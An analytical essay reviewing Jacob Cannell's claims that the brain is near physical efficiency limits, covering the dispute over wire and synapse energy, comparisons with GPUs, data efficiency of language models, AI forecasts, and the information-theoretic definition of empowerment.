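Memory chips make roughly one error in 10²² writes, so their minimum energy is about 25 kT, or 0.65 electronvolts. A machine with a less symmetrical control signal could use less. So 1 electronvolt is a fair estimate for the machines we have, but not a thermodynamic limit. After this exchange, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

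### The dispute over wires

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's essay but couldn't check the physics himself, so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) he offered a reward for checking it. Much of the discussion concerned wires. In Cannell's nanometre-by-nanometre model, sending one bit one millimetre takes between 10 and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). He considered this an excellent match for the wires in real chips and took it as evidence that his method worked.

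Byrnes, whose training in physics included electronics, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) why he rejected that picture. When a transistor changes the voltage at one end of a short metal wire, the whole wire changes almost together. No bit passes from one nanometre to the next, so the wire has nothing to copy or erase on the way. In his account, chips lose energy because each wire has to be charged up, which takes about

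E = CV²

where C is the wire's capacity to hold charge and V is the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal that stands out from the noise. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both. That is about 700 times more than the wire needs, and because the loss rises with the square of the voltage, it is roughly half a million times larger than necessary. Byrnes rounds this to a million.

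Engineers could exploit the gap by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, or by inventing switches that work at a millivolt. Some of these ideas have been demonstrated in laboratories, but Byrnes didn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon. His estimate for today's chips is close to Cannell's. The match with real wires can't show that Cannell's picture is correct, because a quite different explanation fits them equally well.

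Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested looking for an existing cable that beat Cannell's figure, and a commenter called spxtr found one. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses 906 milliwatts as heat. The remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore between 0.05 and 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. This figure assumes ideal equipment at each end, so a working link would use more energy.

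Cannell replied that he shouldn't have called his figure "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between size and energy for wires packed as tightly as possible, and a coaxial cable is far wider than a wire on a chip. He still thought it significant that thin nerve fibres and copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit, even though evolution and engineers worked separately and with very different materials. This similarity is some evidence of a practical barrier, but Byrnes's calculation shows that such a barrier can come from the switches at the ends of the wire.

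In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel split the prize among Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr. He awarded it for new technical arguments and didn't claim to have judged who was right. But he had become much more sceptical, and called Cannell's model of wires "likely invalid". He still found many of the essay's points about design trade-offs sensible.

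Cannell's picture fits nerve fibres better than metal wires. A nerve pulse travels because each stretch of the fibre lets ions in and triggers the next stretch. The cell then has to pump the ions back out, so the brain does use energy to renew its signal along the way. But that doesn't show that the brain's method uses the least energy possible. If a more efficient wire could exist, Cannell's 1-watt minimum for wiring no longer holds, and his case has to rest on the synapses.

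### What a synapse has to do

One participant in the prize discussion thought Cannell's conclusion failed a basic sanity check. A single spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell has to take back up. Thousands of ions then flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them out again. Each of these movements is irreversible and uses energy. It is hard to see how a process with so many redundant steps could be anywhere near the limit.

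Cannell answered that the steps aren't redundant. A synapse stores a strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, adjusts the strength as the brain learns, and amplifies the result so it can travel further. An analog device needs many particles to do this precisely. His formula gives about 100,000, which he says matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane in a typical transmission.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the number of carriers depends so strongly on the precision. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels and so quadruples the carriers needed. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight while they learn. But the hippocampal measurements he cites put the average synapse at around 5 bits. By the same formula, a 5-bit multiplication would need 1/64 as many carriers as an 8-bit one. Its minimum energy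 would be around 160 electronvolts, and the brain's 600,000 would be roughly 4,000 times that.

Cannell responds that synapses vary in size and precision. Most fall well below 8 bits, he says, but the precise ones use so much more energy that they dominate the average. His estimate could hold if enough synapses are precise. He also argues that a synapse has to store its strength more precisely than it uses it, because learning adds up many small, noisy corrections. This is sensible, since a coarse scale would lose small changes. But it is weaker support for an 8-bit multiplication every time a signal arrives. Cannell himself notes that artificial networks can store weights at 8 bits but multiply at 4 or fewer.

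Other participants questioned whether synapses multiply at all. One pointed out that simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is calculating. Similarly, multiplication may describe a synapse well without being what the brain needs the synapse to do. A chip rated at a million calculations a second will multiply whatever numbers a user supplies, whereas nobody can give a brain a list of numbers and get 10¹⁴ products back. The critic also expected that the brain could lose many neurons and still compute much the same things.

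Cannell replied that the same is true of a graphics processor running a student's badly designed network. Much of its work is wasted, but engineers still count its operations in the usual way and treat the waste as a fault in the software. That is a fair way to rate hardware, but it narrows his claim to the brain's hardware. Synapses could be efficient multipliers even if the brain used many multiplications to recognise a face or plan a journey. Cannell argues separately that it uses few, and his strongest arguments concern vision.

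The dispute over what counts as an operation also affects estimates of the brain's computing power. Cannell's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from counting synaptic events and treating each as one multiplication or a handful of them. It is an estimate of the operations a machine would need to copy the brain synapse by synapse. A machine that reached the same results by another method might need far fewer.

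When pressed, Cannell made a more modest claim. He said he wasn't certain that synapses come nearly as close to the thermodynamic limit as physics allows, even among irreversible machines. He thought they were "reasonably efficient in a pareto tradeoff sense", meaning that an engineer couldn't improve one quality, such as energy use, without giving up another, such as size or speed. This is much more plausible than the claim that the brain is near a thermodynamic limit, but it is harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what all the alternative designs could achieve.

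### Size, cooling and speed

Cannell thinks a computer as powerful as the brain could be 10 to 100 times smaller in each dimension, and that the need to stay cool is part of the reason why the brain isn't. He supports this with the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation:

P/A = σT⁴

P is the power, A the surface area, T the temperature and σ a constant. With 10 watts and an area of 0.01 square metres, an uncooled brain would get hot enough to boil blood. If it were ten times smaller in each dimension, with the same power, its area would be 100 times smaller and its temperature about three times higher, at almost 1,200 kelvin.

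The calculation has several problems. A sphere with the brain's volume of about 1,000 cubic centimetres has nearly five times the surface area that Cannell uses. Putting that area into the same formula gives a temperature below freezing. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's reply pointed out that the brain loses its heat to the blood flowing through it, so radiation is almost irrelevant. The commenter added that in Cannell's model, a smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less power. Halving the brain's width would halve the power and cut the surface area to a quarter, so twice as much heat would leave each square centimetre. But the heat would also have half as far to travel, so the temperature might not change.

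Cannell doubted this, because a given volume of coolant can carry away only so much heat, and a smaller brain has less room for coolant. The commenter wasn't highly confident about the result either. Cooling must set some limit on how dense a brain can be, but these calculations don't show that the human brain is near that limit.

Cannell's explanation of the brain's low speed, that faster switching uses more power, is more convincing. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Both figures are about a million times lower than for a computer chip. The brain's low voltage can't fully explain this gap, because Cannell estimates that a digital circuit at the same voltage could still switch a thousand times faster. Power use rises in proportion to switching speed, so a machine with the brain's design that used 10 watts at the brain's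 speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

An animal with only 10 watts of power can therefore have a small, fast network or a huge, slow one. Cannell argues that the huge one is better for a learner, which has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly the amount of information a person's senses deliver in a lifetime, after compression. He doubts that this is a coincidence. Both estimates are too uncertain to prove much, but the trade-off between speed and memory is real. An animal also gains little from thinking much faster than its muscles can move.

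### The comparison with chips

Cannell estimated that a graphics processor sold in 2021 could perform about as many low-precision operations a second as a brain, but used about 300 watts, compared with the brain's 10. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chip uses 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation and the brain uses 10⁻¹³. He thought the chips had limited room for improvement. They moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, and the theoretical minimum is one, which suggests a gap of about a factor of 100. After accounting for the wiring between transistors, he estimated that the gap was closer to a factor of ten.

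The comparison changes when it includes memory. A graphics processor keeps most of a network's weights on separate memory chips, centimetres away from the circuits that do the arithmetic. By Cannell's figures, fetching one 8-bit weight takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules, or 100 times the energy the brain uses for a whole synaptic operation. Fetching 10¹⁴ weights a second would take about a kilowatt, not counting the arithmetic. The brain avoids this because a synapse stores its strength where it uses it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there is roughly one output for every 10,000 synapses.

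Programmers reduce the number of fetches from memory by using each weight many times whenever the chip fetches it, for example to process a thousand texts at once. The chips of 2023 could do about 1,000 low-precision calculations in the time it took to fetch one number from memory, so they wasted most of their capacity unless they reused the numbers. They were therefore much closer to the brain's efficiency when they ran many copies of a network together than when they ran one. Cannell estimates that a network the size of a brain would have needed about 1,000 graphics processors to hold it, and that these could then have run about 1,000 copies of it.

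Neuromorphic chips avoid most of this fetching, as synapses do, and some also multiply with analog signals. In the prize discussion, a critic argued that existing processors were far from the limit, citing a claim that analog multiplication could make chips 100 times more energy-efficient. Cannell agreed with the figure and said he had never thought graphics processors were efficient for running neural networks. The best analog designs he had found in the research literature came close to his minimum for a synapse, but only at less than 4 bits of precision.

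## Whether an efficient brain means AI will be brain-like

Even if Cannell is right that the brain does about as well as any conventional machine could on 10 watts, AI developers might still build something quite different. His inference that AI will be brain-like also requires that developers face roughly the limits evolution faced, that one kind of design is best within those limits, and that developers choose designs for their efficiency.

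Cannell expects AGI to become more brain-like once it moves from graphics processors to neuromorphic chips, and the energy argument applies mainly to that later stage.

### The limits developers face

An animal has to find enough food to power its brain, and its head has to fit through a birth canal. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts and fill several buildings. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell imagines a model with 10¹⁵ bits of weights, stored about 3 centimetres from the circuits that use them. Moving every weight to those circuits once takes

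10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres = 3,000 joules

Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, or 30,000 times the power of a brain.

That is the power needed to run one copy of the model, but using each fetched weight in 1,000 conversations at once reduces it to 300 watts per conversation. A 100-megawatt data centre could then move the weights for more than 300,000 conversations at a time, not counting the energy for the arithmetic. Brains could not have evolved a similar saving, because nobody can copy the synapses of one brain into another. Each brain also has to learn from birth, whereas a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over millions of users.

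But copies that share weights can't each learn by changing them. An AI that learned continually from its own job, as an employee does, would need its own weights, and the 300-kilowatt power requirement would return. Developers can partly avoid this by storing a small set of adjustments for each user. Still, the energy argument is strongest for machines that learn as individuals. Cannell similarly says that a neuromorphic machine could run 1,000 different minds where graphics processors run 1,000 copies of one.

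Energy is also a small part of developers' costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that it made up 2–6% of the cost of developing the largest models, with most of the rest going on hardware and staff. Cannell himself estimated that an AI with a brain-sized network would need 1 kilowatt or less if it shared its weights with about 1,000 others. He later put power and cooling at about $2,000 a year and hardware rental at up to $20,000, much less than a programmer's salary. He accepts that AGI could be 100 or even 1,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain and still be worth building, though not a billion times.

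So energy is a weak constraint on the first AGI. It could matter more later, when many AI systems compete for a limited supply of electricity, and it already matters for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

### Whether one design is best

If efficiency is a matter of trade-offs, as Cannell says, many different designs can be efficient. A heavier car is safer but uses more fuel, so a light car and a heavy one can both be efficient. To show that AI must resemble the brain, Cannell has to show that the other efficient designs are unsuitable for intelligence.

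One of Cannell's arguments is that the fastest possible minds will be brain-like, because the brain already uses close to the minimum number of processing steps. People can recognise what they see in about a tenth of a second, and each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only a dozen or so steps. Harder tasks that take a second allow about 100. But two machines could take the same number of steps and do quite different things in each.

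The hardware also affects which designs work well. A convolutional network learns quickly partly because it can use one edge detector across a whole image. Cannell says this would be difficult or impossible for a brain, since each synapse stores its own strength. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, applies the same weights to every word and can compare each word directly with thousands of earlier ones. Reusing weights suits a graphics processor because it saves the energy of fetching them again. Brains and chips both benefit from moving less data, but on a chip this can favour a design that a brain couldn't use.

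Developers have also made AI more brain-like in other ways to cut costs. Many language models now use only a small part of their network for each word. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each word. Most of the brain's neurons are also quiet at any moment. Developers have cut the precision of weights too, in some cases to 4 bits, which is close to the roughly 5 bits Cannell gives for an average synapse.

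Yudkowsky argues that a machine that can perform a billion operations in sequence can do some things far more efficiently than a brain, which can perform only about 100 in sequence each second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell answers that running one instruction at a time wastes most of a chip's circuits, and that the systems leading towards AGI all simulate highly parallel networks. He is right about the networks, but developers also let language models write programs and run them on ordinary processors, which gives the models exact arithmetic and long chains of reliable steps. These systems combine a roughly brain-like network with a processor that has no counterpart in the brain.

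### Birds and aircraft

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, approaches the question through the history of flight. He imagines two people in the late 1800s. One says flying machines will arrive soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. The other objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for early engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Engineers still understood little about birds, and their aircraft used far more energy than birds did.

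More power makes the design problem easier. Kokotajlo says that with engines 100 times stronger for their weight, a crude craft with rotors on two arms would fly. He expects larger networks and longer training to make AGI easier in the same way. But he also says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a much stronger engine, so scale won't make every bad design work.

Kokotajlo's next step undermines the inference from efficiency more directly. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for AGI. Evolution would still have favoured a small, efficient and complicated brain, because a larger one would need more food and make birth harder, and a longer childhood would give an animal more chances to die. In that world, he writes, "my brain would still look the way it does". An efficient brain is therefore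 about as likely whether or not crude designs would also work, so its efficiency is little evidence about which designs are possible.

Kokotajlo wrote his essay mainly to argue against people who think AGI is far off. Cannell agreed with most of it and said the first AGI would probably be less efficient than the brain. Kokotajlo then accepted that the essay didn't contradict Cannell's position, though he still thought Cannell gave energy too much weight. He also calls the history of flight weak evidence because it is only one case.

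The LessWrong essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the same history to defend the comparison with brains. The Wright brothers studied birds, turned what they learned into simple models of lift, and tested these in a wind tunnel. Their aircraft had wings, though without feathers or flapping. Deep learning borrowed from biology in a similar way. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based their 1943 artificial neuron on real ones, convolutional networks drew on studies of the cat's visual cortex, and reinforcement learning took ideas from research on animals.

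This is a good reason to call today's AI partly brain-like, but it weakens another of Cannell's arguments. He treats the success of deep learning as strong evidence that the brain is efficient, because evolution and technology arrived at similar solutions under the same constraints. The similarity is much weaker evidence where engineers copied the brain. Independent evidence has to come from features they didn't copy, such as specialised regions that appear in networks during training.

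Kokotajlo does accept one way to argue from the brain to AI. Someone has to show that AGI needs a certain property of the brain, and that developers won't work out how to reproduce it soon after they have enough computing power. His example of such a property is learning from little data.

### How much data people and machines need

Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in a lifetime, from 5 words a second for 64 years, which leaves no time for sleep or silence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, a person would hear 640 million words in 64 years. Reading would add more, but Cannell's figure is probably several times too high.

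Language models learn from far more words. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 1,100 times Cannell's estimate for a lifetime and 220,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. A year later, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. Many leading developers no longer publish their token counts.

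Cannell acknowledged the gap in 2022, estimating that to match people, a language model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more words than they do. He thought AI had caught up in other areas, including the board game Go. He estimated that a professional player plays 40,000 games in ten years and that DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed about the same number. But he counted AlphaZero's 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions. The correct total is 400 million, or 4 million games at his 100 positions per game. By 2023 he was saying that AlphaZero had trained on far more games than any human expert plays.

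Since 2023, a competition called BabyLM has tested how much language models can learn from closer to the amount of text a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests uses sentence pairs such as "The cats near the door are asleep" and "The cats near the door is asleep". The score is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5, and individual people score about 0.9. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best results in the studies they reviewed were 0.81 with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million.

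Models of this size do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that grammar must be partly innate. One trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of these and did little better than chance at forming questions. Training similar models on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Most models also go through their text between 3 and 10 times, which is more often than a child would hear it. But they get no help from gestures, tone of voice or the objects people are talking about.

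*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent completed round. Some models came close to a version of Llama with 70 billion weights on the grammar pairs, but they fell short of both Llama and people on a broader set of language tasks. In the 100-million-word track, the winning entry for language skills scored 58.4 on average, below the 63.0 that the previous year's best design scored when the organisers retrained it. The small models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which seems to require training on billions of words. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announces a further round that extends the competition beyond English.

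These results partly test Cannell's explanation for the gap. He suggested that models would need less text if they chose informative passages, followed something like a school curriculum and learned what words refer to through other senses. Putting simple text first hasn't given BabyLM entrants consistent gains. Using the model's own errors to guide training has worked better, and the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words concentrated on words that were hard for it to predict. Adding pictures has been disappointing so far, though Charpentier and colleagues think the way the organisers supplied the images may have held models back.

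Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from replacing written text with speech, or with speech addressed to children. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on the grammar pairs as models trained on Wikipedia. They conclude that children and language models process their data in importantly different ways. This counts against Cannell's 2015 view that similar data would produce similar minds, at least for current architectures.

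Counting only words also leaves out most of what people experience. At Cannell's 10 bits per word, 11 trillion words come to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a ninth of his figure for a lifetime of sensory input, so by this measure people receive more data than a language model does. But people born blind learn to speak fluently, so visual input can't be the main reason people need fewer words.

Training on human text probably makes up for several things a model lacks. The text describes a world the model has never touched, records discoveries and skills that many people took lifetimes to acquire, and gives the model a chance to learn patterns that an infant's genes may partly supply. So developers have done without the brain's data efficiency by using what brains have already produced. This works best where people have written a great deal. There is much less writing to learn from for tasks such as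 handling an unfamiliar object with a robot or running an unusual company for ten years, so developers will have more reason to want the brain's way of learning there.

### Do AI models converge with one another?

Cannell's argument would be stronger if different AI systems tended to develop the same internal organisation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models trained for different purposes are converging on a shared description of the world, because the same world produces all their data.

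They tested this by asking whether two models treat the same things as similar. For each item in a collection, they found the k items that each model represented most similarly, and counted the overlap:

score = average of (neighbours that both models share ÷ k)

Vision models that performed well across many tasks resembled one another more than weaker ones did. When language models processed captions and vision models processed the matching pictures, the better language models also matched the vision models more closely. This is surprising because the language models had trained only on text.

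The agreement was far from complete. The score for language and vision models reached about 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared fewer than two of each item's 10 nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for a collection of 1,000 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether such a score shows strong agreement with some noise or large differences that nobody has explained.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed to some extent on which items were close neighbours. Jenelle Feather's experiments also point to differences between networks. They produced images that one network treated like a photograph but that people, and often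 other networks, couldn't recognise.

Even strong convergence could have several causes. Models may converge because they learn about the same world, but many developers also train similar networks on overlapping parts of the internet, with much the same objective. Researchers could separate these influences by comparing systems with different data and learning rules. Current evidence supports some shared structure in how models represent objects and words. We can infer much less from it about planning or motivation, where a resemblance to people would matter more.

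### The forecasts of 2015 and 2022

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell said that simple architectures combined with general learning were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one. At the time, a single graphics processor could run networks of about 10 million neurons. A reader objected that deep learning needed far more examples than people do, and that AI researchers tend to claim the brain works like whichever technique is popular. The reader was right about the data, but general learners did keep improving as they grew, which is Cannell's most successful forecast.

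Cannell's more specific ideas about architecture did less well. He emphasised recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves as the brain does, and mentioned two designs in which such a network controlled a separate memory. Transformers largely replaced recurrent networks in language models, though they kept the idea of looking things up in a memory. Developers still train with backpropagation, not the target propagation that Cannell thought the brain might use. So AI has become more brain-like in relying on learning, but it hasn't moved steadily towards the brain's particular design.

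Cannell's forecast about neuromorphic hardware hasn't had a proper test. He expects neuromorphic designs to win when ordinary chips stop becoming more efficient, and this hasn't happened yet. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as many 16-bit operations per watt as its A100 of 2020, which is still consistent with his 2022 forecast that the energy efficiency of ordinary chips would improve less than tenfold. Developers train and run the leading models on graphics processors and similar chips, as he expected for early AGI. Hala Point, a large neuromorphic machine that Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, about 1.4% of the neurons and 0.06% of the synapses in his estimate for the brain.

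Cannell correctly expected developers to shape AI mainly through its training data. But he imagined them raising minds in virtual worlds, starting with simple ones that contained no computers, so that an AI wouldn't suspect it was in a simulation. Language models instead start with a huge collection of text that includes descriptions of computers, simulations and AI itself. Developers then train many of them further in simulated workplaces and on coding problems. The content is human, but the order is very different from the one in which children learn.

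He expected language models to need slightly more than 10¹⁴ weights, about as many as the brain has synapses, to roughly match human performance on benchmarks. This now looks much too high. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, or 1% of that number. Models of around this size have matched or beaten people on many of the benchmarks in use when he wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the brain's synapses control the body or store personal memories, but it suggests that AI can do a lot of intellectual work without a network the size of a brain.

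His estimate of computing power was better. In 2023 he estimated that training human-level AGI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, based on what a brain does in about 32 years. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he also claimed credit for predicting that AGI would need training on a brain-like scale. Developers have since used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and their systems are far more capable than those of 2023, though people disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. The estimate was a reasonable guide to when AI would become very capable, but its wide range made it hard to prove wrong.

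Cannell wrote in 2022 that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, we could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about $1 million, but nobody knows them yet. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. This doesn't refute Cannell, because his forecast assumes we know those secrets, but it shows how much of his low figure depends on better algorithms rather than cheaper energy.

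He also expected the world's graphics processors to have more computing power than all human brains combined within about a decade. He calculated that Nvidia's output in 2021 equalled about 5 million brains, so reaching 8 billion would take a 1,600-fold increase. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,600-fold increase takes about nine years, so his forecast is on course if his figure for one brain is right.

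### Programmes that want more from the brain

Some prominent researchers think current methods still leave out something important about how brains learn. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both work on reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has relied too much on human data. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable outcomes such as a change in someone's heart rate or an exam result. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues this approach.

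Silver and Sutton expect their agents to find ways of reasoning that are more efficient than human language, so the agents might think less like people even though they would learn more like animals. Cannell's argument that AI will have human-like thoughts relies heavily on training with human text, so it would apply less to a system that learned mainly from its own experience.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, thinks AI needs a better model of the physical world. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that predicts what will happen in abstract terms, not in every detail. In a video of a tree, it might predict that the branches will sway but ignore the movement of each leaf. The system would use its predictions to plan. A fixed module would measure discomfort, somewhat as pain and hunger do in animals, and a second module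 would learn to anticipate that discomfort. This design resembles Byrnes's account of the steering subsystem and its predictors more closely than most AI designs do.

LeCun's team at Meta tested the prediction part in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it hadn't seen. The small amount of robot data is encouraging, but a million hours is more than a century of video. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to continue working on world models.

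The Astera Institute, a private research foundation in California where Byrnes works, starts from neuroscience. It supports work on AGI and research led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao on how the brain represents the world. If this approach produced a system that learned as well as a person from similar experience, that would be better evidence for Cannell's view than any estimate of the energy a synapse needs. If developers reach AGI first by scaling and adapting current models, his long-term forecast could still come true, but the brain's particular methods would have proved unnecessary.

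### What efficiency implies for progress beyond human level

Cannell argues against a sudden leap beyond human level on the grounds that an efficient brain leaves AI little room to improve once it has matched people. *You aren’t really engaging with the evidence*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the further argument that slow progress would give developers many attempts at making AI safe.

He supports this with a calculation about retraining. To improve its basic design, an AI has to train a successor. He estimates that a million high-end graphics processors were in use in 2023, and together they could do about 10²⁶ operations in a day. He assumes that each new level of ability needs ten times as much computing as the last. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ operations, the next level would take 10²⁷, or more than a week with all of these processors. If human-level AI took only 10²⁴, he thinks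 an AI might rise three levels in a week. By his own figures, though, it would rise only two levels in that time and reach the third nearly two weeks after the start.

The processor count is out of date, since Nvidia now sells millions of faster chips a year. A larger problem is that the calculation limits only one route to improvement and doesn't set a maximum level of intelligence. Critics have pointed out that an AI could use the output of several power stations, and that even a few weeks would leave people little time to respond. Many copies of a system could also work together, and share what they learn far more easily than people can.

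Better software could speed up the process without any change in hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. Cannell expects such progress to stay gradual, because evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely and arrived at neural networks. Progress has been fairly smooth so far, but people did nearly all of that research, so it may not be a good guide to how fast AI could find improvements itself.

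## Empowerment as an objective

Cannell's claim that empowerment explains most human motives doesn't depend on how much energy a synapse uses. Empowerment has an exact definition, so we can calculate it for simple cases and check what it rewards.

### Information as a measure of control

The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to analyse communication. The entropy H(Y) of an uncertain quantity Y is roughly the average number of bits it takes to record its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

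I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If X is what a person types and Y is what appears on a distant screen, I(X;Y) is the amount of the message that gets through. It depends partly on the sender, since a person who only ever types the letter A transmits nothing. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over every way of using the line:

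C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

where p(x) is how often the sender uses each input.

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent as both sender and receiver. Its actions are the message, and its own later observations are the screen. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; S′)

A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, and S′ is what the agent observes after the last of them. Later researchers often use the state of the world in place of the observation.

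The maximum describes what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it, so a person standing still in an open field has more empowerment than a person pacing a cell. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximum a device for scoring a state. An agent that seeks empowerment compares the states it can reach and moves towards the one with the highest score.

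### A small grid

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* works through the case of an agent on a square grid. It has five actions: it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It always knows its position, and each action has a certain result. Nothing about the outcome is then uncertain once the actions are fixed, and the formula reduces to

E = log₂ N

where N is the number of different cells the agent can end up in. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many lead to the same place. Going left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice.

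| Starting position | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead end of a corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |

An agent that follows these scores will leave dead ends and head for open ground without being told anything about mazes. It will also avoid a predator if it calculates far enough ahead. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so N is 1 and its empowerment is zero.

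The scores also depend on what the agent can perceive. Suppose the grid contains a box the agent can push. With five steps, the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits far from the box and up to 7.79 bits close to it, because there it can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't see the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. So although the formula is the same for every agent, something else has to determine what each agent senses.

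Noise reduces the score. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which should light a different lamp, but the wrong lamp lights 10% of the time. With reliable buttons the agent would have 1 bit of empowerment. With the faulty ones it has

E = 1 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If the buttons lit the lamps at random, the empowerment score would be zero, however many lamps there were, because the agent couldn't control which ones lit. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* applies empowerment to groups of moving agents. An agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict, so the agents learned to avoid collisions without a rule against them.

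### Approximating the score

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are about 10 million ten-step sequences and 95 trillion twenty-step sequences. On a grid without noise, a program can count the reachable cells instead, and only 841 are within twenty steps of an open position. With noise, researchers often use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every sequence the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average. This requires the probability of each outcome for every sequence, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while it is operating.

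Some researchers estimate empowerment by counting reachable states. The count is exact when each action has only one possible result, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If pressing either of two buttons lights one of two lamps at random, the count gives 1 bit because two outcomes are possible, but the true empowerment is zero.

For continuous movement, a common shortcut for calculating empowerment is to assume that small actions have proportionate effects and that the noise follows a bell curve. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method, dividing a fixed amount of effort among the directions in which the agent has most influence. The noise is essential because an agent that could move and sense with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment. The result is reliable only where effects are proportionate to actions.

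Variational methods, which Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied to empowerment in 2015, train a second network to guess which action produced an outcome. The quality of its guesses gives a lower bound on the information:

I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A|S′)

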